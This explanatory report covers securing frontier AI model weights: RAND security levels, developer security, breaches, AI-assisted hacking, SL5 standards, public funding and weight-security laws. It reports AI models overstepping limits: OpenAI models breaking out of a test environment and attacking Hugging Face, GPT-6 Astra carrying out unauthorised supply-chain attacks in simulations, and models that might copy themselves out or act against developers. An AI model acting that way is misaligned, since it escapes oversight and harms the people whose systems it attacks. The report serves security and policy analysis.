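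By RAND's definitions, the leading states can each carry out more than 100 of the standard operations that SL4 addresses per year, but only a handful of the operations that SL5 addresses. A company that moves from SL3 to SL4 therefore stops most state attacks but remains open to the most dangerous ones. To steal its weights, a state would have to use its best people and tools, which it then couldn't use elsewhere.

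### Where developers stand

Three outsiders have assessed how secure AI companies are. Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, made an "informed guess" in February 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. *Implications of the AI security gap* described AI companies as "a long way from state-proof security" but did not give a level.

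These estimates are consistent with each other, but none is an audit. The people who made them belong to the same professional circles and may rely on some of the same conversations. Thiergart, who stressed that companies do not publish this information, also said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops. RAND's list for SL2 rules that out, so even SL2 may have been too high an estimate for some companies.

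The companies' own commitments are also hard to interpret. The ailabwatch post *AI companies aren't planning to secure* examined the security standard that Anthropic set for models at its third AI safety level, or ASL-3. (Unlike RAND's scale, which is based on who might attack a model, this one is based on how dangerous the model is.) Anthropic did not promise protection against insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. According to the post, this exception probably covers many employees, and a company vulnerable to them is also vulnerable to any outsider who can hack one of them.

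ailabwatch presumed that Anthropic had added the exception at the last minute because it could not meet the earlier version. That is a guess about the company's motives, but the point about insiders holds whatever the motives were. For the next level, ASL-4, Anthropic said that its standard would protect against theft by states and that it would specify the details later. The blog did not find this credible without more of a plan.

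The most recent evidence is a set of security reviews, reported by the *Financial Times* in December 2026, that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Such reviews should be more reliable than outsiders' guesses, though a newspaper's account of them is weaker evidence than a published audit. The finding is compatible with SL3 but hard to reconcile with SL4. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training, partly to protect its weights better, also suggests it did not think its security was good enough for its next model.

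### The record of thefts and breaches

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of frontier model weights up to December 2025, and there appears to have been none during 2026. Hackers did break into AI companies, but they took other things.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks on Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In the first, a criminal group stole billing information and secrets, such as the digital keys that programs use to connect to one another. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, reached those machines the next day and ran their own work on them. They gained access to datasets and other AI-related data, among other things. Greig does not list model weights among the stolen material. Some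 customers of Notion, a workplace software company, were also affected.

Fireworks had to deal with a weakness at its supplier, and Notion with one at Fireworks. States have also attacked targets through their suppliers. Ladish recounted how Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and working their way towards better-protected ones. A frontier developer that depends on outside data centres, chips and software has many suppliers that attackers could use this way, which is why SL3 requires their security to match its own.

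Employees can also steal secrets. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, although people generally regard Google as one of the industry's leaders in security. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a new kind of intruder, OpenAI's models. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models had first broken out of a testing environment.

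Ladish pointed out that most of the targets in leaked records of the US National Security Agency never appeared in any public report of a breach. The lack of a confirmed weight theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen frontier weights, and a 10% chance that such a theft would become public. The absence of reports should lower their 50% estimate only to about 47%.

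### When the attacker is an AI model

RAND made its estimates in 2024, when skilled people did most of the work in a serious cyberattack. That is changing quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

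Eight months later, the institute published results for Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security controls and that the designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), that model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

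Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start.

Switching off the safeguards makes the test less relevant to a criminal who uses the public service, but not to a state that has an unrestricted model of its own. The lack of defenders matters more for weight theft, because a thief who gets into a network must still copy the weights out, and a good security team would be watching for that. The test shows that a model can get through a fairly well-protected network on its own, which no model was known to be able to do a year earlier, but it does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could steal OpenAI's weights.

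Tests on real products give more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which a model must find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are not a very precise guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, which are presumably closer to what a top state team does.

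Cheap attacks matter even if each one is unlikely to succeed. RAND's scores are for a single operation, and RAND notes that repeated attempts are more likely to succeed overall. If an attempt costs $168 and has a 1% chance of working, 100 attempts cost $16,800 and have a 63% chance of at least one success. A real attacker would do worse, because the attempts would not be independent and a defender might notice the early failures. Still, a criminal group with a good AI model could become much more like a state hacking team, and defences that were enough for SL3 in 2024 might no longer stop the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

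Withholding the best models from criminals only delays their access to similar capabilities. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap continues, models that anyone can download might match the two Astra models in the first half of 2027.

Thiergart argued that companies should also treat the models inside their own networks as a new kind of insider threat, since the models may work with little supervision and may not share the company's goals. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. RAND's insider defences, such as requiring several people to approve access, should help here too, but RAND designed them for employees, who work at human speed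 and can be deterred by the threat of losing their jobs.

### AI on the side of the defenders

The same abilities help defenders, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner to fix. AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud research platform. RAND lists such mistakes among the ways attackers can get in, and AI is well suited to finding them because the work is mostly patient checking. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK technology ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes similar work on a larger scale, using frontier models to defend government systems. It also cautions that tests in simulated environments give only a limited understanding of what happens in real ones.

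Defenders can benefit from using new AI models before attackers do. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Frontier developers are in the best position because they can use a new model to test their own networks before anyone outside has it. SL4 already requires a company to be able to discover unknown flaws and to attempt to steal its own weights, and AI should make both much cheaper.

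The advantage helps only organisations that act on what they find. An attacker can exploit a flaw within hours, while a company may need weeks to fix it without breaking something else. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix had become available. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

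AI is also less useful against some of the other attacks on RAND's list. It won't stop a spy agency from bribing an engineer or tampering with a chip before delivery. If AI helps developers close most of the gaps in their software, states will probably rely more on recruiting insiders and compromising suppliers.

### Is it realistic to keep weights from a state?

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses the term "security doomers" for people who doubt that it is worth trying to make model weights secure against states. His essay sets out their case and then answers it. He also discussed the matter with Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, in *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, a podcast from CSIS, a Washington research organisation.

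People who doubt that AI companies can keep states out point out that an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. States also have far more resources than companies. RAND cites a 2023 statement by the FBI director which implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. States have broken into intelligence agencies and a heavily guarded nuclear site, so a company whose employees dislike even minor precautions, such as using a separate work phone, seems unlikely to keep them out.

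Even if a company could achieve state-proof security, the doubters think it would have to give up too much to do so. Brundage grants that a company only a few months ahead of its rivals could not accept a measure that halved the speed of its research or made its researchers leave for a competitor. *Implications of the AI security gap* similarly predicts that state-proof security would greatly slow research on both AI safety and capabilities. On this view, a company that made itself secure would fall so far behind that its weights would no longer be the most important ones to protect.

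Brundage argues that protecting weights is much easier than protecting everything a company knows. Like RAND, he bases this on the size of the file and the small number of people who need direct access to it. A developer could keep the file on a highly secure system, let questions and answers through a few closely monitored channels, and require several people to approve any transfer of the file. Only the most sensitive models would need the strictest version of these measures. Companies and governments could also share the cost of developing the security tools, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of using them.

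Brundage gives two examples of successful security. No one has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, and a few organisations guard the private cryptographic keys that make secure internet connections possible, even though a stolen key could be worth billions of dollars. The comparison with keys is helpful but imperfect. A key is tiny, and a device can use it without revealing it. Model weights have to be spread over many chips that run all day, often in several data centres, and confidential computing on that scale was not available when Brundage wrote.

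The experts RAND interviewed were just as divided. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease this conflict, because people could work with a model without being able to copy it. This supports Brundage's view that good design can make security less burdensome.

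Another objection is that weights are the wrong thing to protect. A later RAND report estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who stole the ideas behind those algorithms could save years of work. Unlike weights, these ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so a company can't keep them on a few secure servers. Brundage agrees that protecting most of them would cost too much, but replies that a thief would still need computing hardware to turn them into a model. That reply is strongest when the thief is a state that is short of chips. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, though Brundage thinks an attacker would still want the weights in some cases.

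Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, questions how much some thieves would gain, arguing that a thief who sold access to a stolen model would be easy to catch. During training, the developer could teach the model a hidden response to a secret phrase, and later try the phrase on any suspicious service. This could deter criminals who want to sell access openly, but it would not help against a spy agency that uses the model in secret, and Banerjee considers states the more serious threat.

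Security would matter even if a rival state had equally good models and no reason to steal any. Thiergart argued that the rival might then prefer sabotage, such as secretly damaging a model or its training data. If AI is speeding up its own development at that point, a company might never recover the weeks or months it lost. Someone who can copy the weights may also be able to change them, so many of the same defences would protect against both theft and sabotage.

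## Are governments paying for the security research?

Reaching SL5 would take hardware and software that nobody has built yet. Governments fund some of the work to develop them, but they have announced far larger sums for using AI than for protecting AI models from theft. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had at most $10 million for all its work in fiscal year 2026.

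### Why developers may wait for someone else to pay

A good design for a tamper-resistant chip can protect every developer that uses it, including those that paid nothing towards the research, whereas a guard protects only one building. Suppose such a chip would cost $200 million to develop and five developers would each gain $60 million from it. Together they would gain $300 million, so the chip is worth developing. But no developer will spend $200 million to gain $60 million, and each would rather wait for another to pay, which economists call the free-rider problem.

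The $60 million also leaves out any external harm the chip would prevent. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, which costs the company nothing in peacetime. In the chip example, a government could get the work done by paying a little over $140 million, because one developer would then gain by paying the rest.

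Some of the research may happen without public money. A single developer large enough to gain $250 million from the chip would pay the whole cost itself, so a subsidy would only replace the company's own spending. A supplier can also develop the technology and sell it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers in regulated industries increasingly want proof that an AI company's staff cannot read their data. Hardware that provides this proof can also protect weights. Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon is working on it with Anthropic.

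Ordinary customers have little reason to pay for protection against the best spies in the world. Gekker and colleagues estimate that private investment could get AI companies to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two or three. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies.

### A draft of what SL5 would require

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, released a first draft of a standard for SL5. By then its technical side had grown to about 100 people from AI companies, data centre operators and government. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls that the US government already uses. It focuses on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

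The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nevo also argues for an option instead of an immediate requirement, because developing security tools does not slow anyone's research until a company has to use them. The Task Force's date looks optimistic next to the five-year estimate that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, which points to the middle of 2031. The two groups are not rivals, since the draft thanks Gekker, among others, for contributing.

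Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get most of a model's value from using it internally, so it could keep the model on a network with no outside connections. That partly answers RAND's worry that customers expect models to be online. An isolated network would not suit a company that still depends on selling access to its best model.

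### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted

Developers can already encrypt weights in storage and while sending them over a network. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, which leaves them vulnerable. Confidential computing confines the decrypted weights to a sealed part of the chip.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. The chip uses that key to sign a report on which program it is running.
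3. The developer's server checks the report. If the program is an approved one, the server sends the chip a second key, which unlocks the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, does the computation, and encrypts the results before the rest of the computer can read them.

Someone who has taken over the surrounding computer should then see only encrypted data. But Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this isolation, and that vendors do not claim their commercial products resist physical attacks. A thief might also copy the weights out by combining operations that the chip permits individually. Researchers have proposed a design that checks the order of operations, but new hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies need to tell chip makers early what they want.

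Gekker and colleagues develop a more ambitious idea, a sealed device for weights of the kind RAND recommended. Their secure weight module would keep the weights in memory that can be written only once, perform only the operations a model needs to produce an answer, and have no operating system to hack. Leading firms estimate that making such hardware tamper-resistant against states would take between 18 months and four years, and the complete module is probably several years away. It would also have to be fast enough to use, which perhaps means a performance loss of less than 10%. Even a perfect module would not stop a rival from using the model's answers for distillation, a problem nobody has solved.

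### Limits on what can leave the data centre

The draft standard puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", separate areas inside the isolated network. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second, and the limit holds even if an attacker controls all the software inside.

If a developer wants the theft of the 3-terabyte file in the earlier example to take at least three years, it has to limit this connection to about 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words, per second. As before, that is enough for researchers but far too little for a large public service. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only nine months, so the developer would need to set the limit somewhat lower to leave a margin.

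Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within a low limit. The enclave could send only a model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning. Or the model could write a plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave could carry it out.

Training is harder to do within the transfer limit. Each enclave must be in one building, and any transfer above the limit must be made on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several sites, unless developers can manage with roughly daily deliveries of drives. The alternative is a fast encrypted link between sites, but the Task Force does not know whether one could withstand the best state hackers. A limit on data also does little to protect research ideas, which, as Thiergart pointed out in 2025, can be just a couple of lines of code.

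### Software that comes with a proof

Testing can find bugs in a program but cannot show that none remain, because nobody can try every possible input. Formal verification produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. Gekker and colleagues would like proofs for the equipment that limits outgoing data, the barriers between AI agents that share a computer, and the logs of what the agents did.

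Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls the rest of a computer. Verifying its roughly 10,000 lines of code took about 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, put the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and much new research, and thought it could repeat the work in under 10. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines. At seL4's rate, even a million lines would take 2,000 person-years.

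AI is bringing down the cost of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 900 times the length of the proof for seL4.

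The 20 person-years for one kernel can't be compared directly with 123 libraries, because the new proofs establish much less. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one type of computer. They show that these programs will not crash or misuse memory, but a program that never crashes could still send the weights to the wrong person. The seL4 proof established a stronger result, that the kernel does what its specification describes.

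Still, memory-handling errors are among the most common ways for hackers to get into software, so ruling them out automatically would be very useful. If AI can write most of the proofs, the scarce skill becomes deciding what to prove. The project is also an example of a company producing security research that others can use for free, which we would expect to see only occasionally if the free-rider argument is right.

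### Checks on people

Technical barriers do not stop an employee who has the authority to switch them off. The draft standard therefore requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, and two vetted people to be present in the areas that house them. A spy agency would have to recruit two employees instead of one. Staff fall into five levels based on what they can access. At the lowest level, the company does basic background checks. At the highest levels, it interviews the employee and their references, monitors the employee's work closely, and restricts what the employee can do after leaving.

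Thiergart and colleagues consider this the strongest scheme a private company could realistically run, but they are not sure it is strong enough for SL5. An ordinary employer checks little more than criminal records and previous jobs. Government investigators can look into someone's finances and foreign contacts, and lying to them can be a crime. Since full security clearances are too slow for AI companies, Gekker and colleagues suggest the government could run only some of the checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. These checks would require legal authority and investigators more than research money. Nevo cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent.

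The first version of the standard leaves two problems for researchers. It has no measures aimed specifically at AI models that act against their developer. It also requires companies to screen outside data for hidden attacks before training on it, although no known method can do this reliably against a skilled attacker.

### Which work experts would fund first

Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. In a workshop, 14 of them scored possible projects by importance, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Confidential computing came fourth, partnerships between government and industry sixth, the secure weight module eighth and formal verification ninth.

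None of these four made the separate list of the ten most cost-effective projects, which began with a shared library of security tools and guidance. They may still be good value, because a project also scored lower if other people were already working on it. Hard, slow and important projects are the ones a small organisation is least able to take on, so they are natural candidates for public money.

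The panel was small. Three of the people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

### What governments have paid and promised

The table lists some of the main public sums. The American figures come from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) and Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The others come from the governments' own announcements.

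| Recipient or programme | Sum | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated | Testing and standards |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | In a bill that a House committee approved | Testing and standards |
| US research agencies | $5 billion | Pledged in 2026 | Using AI in science |
| UK taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | £100 million | Announced in 2023 | Testing and safety research |
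| Safeguarded AI, at the UK research agency ARIA | £59 million | Announced in 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about AI systems |
| EU fund for large AI computing centres | €20 billion | Announced in 2025 | Building computing capacity |

None of these sums is specifically for protecting model weights, though some of the work they fund could help. ARIA's programme, for instance, may produce tools for formal verification. No country seems to have a published total for spending on weight security. Several agencies share the work, budgets rarely separate it from other cybersecurity, and some of it may be secret.

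The American figures are still unsettled. The House science committee unanimously approved the CAISI bill in June 2026, but it only authorises spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also proposed removing a cap on how many critical technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew that proposal too. Even $100 million would be a fiftieth of the $5 billion pledge for science, and CAISI would spend much of it on testing.

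Other American agencies fund related research:

- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme to translate old software into a programming language that prevents many memory errors. It also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws, which ended in 2025 with a first prize of $4 million.
- IARPA, which does similar work for the intelligence agencies, ran a programme to detect hidden backdoors in AI models.
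- The National Science Foundation shared the cost of a $20 million programme on safe machine learning with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) has had an AI Security Center since 2023, but its budget is classified.
- The Department of Energy's laboratories have long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, though Gekker and colleagues say their early partnerships with AI companies focused on science.

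The AI Cyber Challenge uses AI for cyber defence, which protects software in general. It could make weights safer by removing flaws from programs that AI companies use, but it does not produce sealed chips or vetted staff. The backdoor research is about whether someone has tampered with a model, so it is more relevant to sabotage than to theft.

The immediate outlook for American research budgets is poor. Kovac reports that the White House's senior science adviser told Congress in July that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The government is running on temporary funding that expires on December 11, 2026. Funding levels for the rest of the year are still under negotiation, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes cuts to civilian research. For comparison, the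 draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips and many other goods.

### From the AI Action Plan to a possible sprint

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan promised that government agencies would write technical standards for high-security AI data centres meant for military and intelligence work. They would also help American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders, and set up a centre for sharing information about threats. DARPA would lead research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The plan was a policy statement and provided no money itself.

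About a year later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, released a draft on data centre security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats to AI data centres, identifies gaps in their protection and makes basic recommendations. NIST is also adapting its general security controls to AI systems, one type of use at a time, and adoption is voluntary. This work is useful because companies cannot easily buy or build to a standard that does not exist, but identifying a gap in chip security does not fund the work needed to close it.

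Nevo's proposal, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is a more direct plan for spending public money. The White House would coordinate a two- to three-year sprint. DARPA would work on rewriting insecure software and start a formal verification programme for frontier AI. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would also fund secure chips until they were close to commercial use. The government would release some of its own anti-tamper technology, which it has been reluctant to share. That could be cheaper than paying companies to reinvent it.

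For buildings, Nevo suggests starting with a feasibility study and then a small pilot data centre that could run models but not train them. It could serve government customers and house a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres, owned by the government, would come last and would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be 2,000 times CAISI's appropriation for 2026. The NIST draft covers some of what a feasibility study would, but the expensive stages would need money that only Congress can provide.

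A government could also start with the cheaper parts. Nevo thinks each measure would help even without the rest of the sprint, and a pilot would show whether a full-scale facility was worth building. A government that waits cannot make up the lost time by spending more later, because designing a chip or constructing a building takes years.

### What companies and donors pay for

AI companies, chip makers and cloud providers probably spend much more on security than these public programmes do, but they rarely publish how much of that money goes to protecting weights. Much of it pays for their own guards, software and staff rather than for research that others can use.

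The nonprofit effort on SL5 is small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a team of six, supported by a larger group of volunteers and advisers. The team plans to build prototypes and propose research partnerships to agencies such as DARPA. The incubator multipliercg is looking for people to start new projects in the field, and its *Securing AI from exfiltration* mentions another group, Intelligence Security Lab, that is working on highly secure computing clusters. A few million dollars from a donor can pay for a draft standard or a prototype, but not for a new generation of chips.

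Governments can also encourage private spending without a large research budget. Thiergart suggested giving companies cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, if their data centres reach a certain security level. For a company short of power, this might be worth more than a grant. But such incentives would reward companies for installing protections that already exist, and would do less to encourage research whose results any competitor could use.

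## What do laws in force require of developers?

At least four laws deal with the security of model weights. California's and the European Union's already apply, while New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The three American laws require large developers to publish and follow a security plan, but let each developer decide how much protection to promise. Only the EU law sets a standard, requiring "adequate" security.

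### Promising protection and achieving it

A law that requires a restaurant to display its own kitchen rules imposes a disclosure duty, while one that requires it to store meat below 5°C imposes a performance duty. A restaurant with poor rules can meet the disclosure duty but not the performance duty.

The American laws go a little further than disclosure, because a developer must also comply with the plan it publishes. The state can penalise a company that promises to encrypt its weights and doesn't, but a company can limit this obligation by promising less.

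| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (plan and audit: January 2028) | August 2025 (fines: August 2026) |
| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, or chosen by the Commission |
| Company revenue | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
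| Duty on weights | Publish and follow a plan | Publish and follow a detailed plan | Publish and follow a plan | Provide adequate protection |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
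| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

Only companies that meet the revenue minimum must have a plan. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting incidents. A chip that performs a million billion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

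### California: follow your own plan

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists ten subjects that the plan must cover. The seventh is the developer's cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The law does not define "unreleased", but the term probably includes the weights of a closed model that customers use through a service, since the company has not released the weights themselves.

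SB 53 requires the plan to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, but it does not say which attackers the developer must be able to stop. A plan that covers criminals but not nation-states would probably be legal. The plan must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards and industry best practices. Voluntary standards, such as NIST's, can become binding this way, because a developer that writes one into its plan then has to follow it.

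The developer can also weaken its plan, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. ailabwatch had to guess why Anthropic added an exception for some insiders to its ASL-3 standard, and a company making a similar change today would have to give a reason. However, a developer can remove details from the published plan to protect its cybersecurity, provided it describes what sort of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. Some secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the part of the plan that deals with weights.

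Developers would not have to report most thefts of weights. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy agency copied a model and used it quietly, the theft would not qualify. A theft could also become reportable if it led to a catastrophe, but by then a report would be too late to help anyone prepare. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as an autonomous cyberattack.

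SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its whistleblower protections, which cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. Under this definition, a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. A security engineer who guards the weights therefore has a good claim to protection when telling the Attorney General that the company is breaking its plan. This protection matters because people outside the company are unlikely to find out any other way.

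### New York and Illinois: the same promise, with more supervision

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, repeats California's wording on weights and, like California's law, requires a developer to report a theft only if it causes injury. It differs in requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the security of its weights, which makes it harder to satisfy the law with a vague plan.

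New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, and large developers will fund the office. The office can write rules, including extra reporting and publication requirements. It could perhaps use this power to learn more about security, but the law does not clearly authorise it to set a minimum level of protection.

The first version of the RAISE Act was stricter. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, notes that the original bill required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the original bill's broader definition of an incident, which could include the compromise of weights if there was clear evidence that it had raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody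 had been hurt.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law sets out what companies must publish but no longer requires them to have reasonable security.

Something similar had happened in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required reasonable protection against theft, including by "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for state hackers and similar groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later. In both states, the legislature approved a performance duty, but the governor would accept only a duty to publish and follow a plan. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds more generally that the strictest state bills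 on frontier AI have failed, while those that resemble what companies already do have become law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor can see the complete security plan. It assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

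The outside audit fixes a weakness of the other two state laws, because the auditor will see what the public can't. But the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. The state receives only the redacted report, so officials may not learn much about how well the weights are protected.

Many of the main duties in the Illinois law, including the security plan, begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In 2027 a large developer will mainly have to register with the state, pay a fee and report incidents. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, therefore overstates the law by describing it as requiring safeguards against theft from January 2027.

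### The European Union: an "adequate" level

The EU AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. As CSIS points out, the EU can also designate smaller models.

Article 55(1)(d) requires the company to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for such a model and its physical infrastructure. This is a performance duty, so a company that publishes a plan and follows it exactly still breaks the law if the protection is inadequate. The Act does not define "adequate", so a company cannot tell from the text alone whether it needs something like SL3 or SL4.

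A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, fills in some of the detail. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it is meeting its duties. A company that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. The Code's approach to security has two steps:

1. The company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who are not states, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do.
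2. The company puts in place measures that meet the goal. The Code lists many of these, such as a register of every place where weights are stored, encryption in storage and transit, and defences against models that try to copy themselves out. A company can replace most of them with alternatives that achieve the same purpose.

The Code's minimum security goal is close to RAND's SL3. A company whose model would be valuable to a foreign government should arguably expect that government to attack, and so aim higher. But the company makes this judgment first, and the Commission would have to argue that it was wrong. The Code therefore limits a company's choice of security plan without setting a fixed security level.

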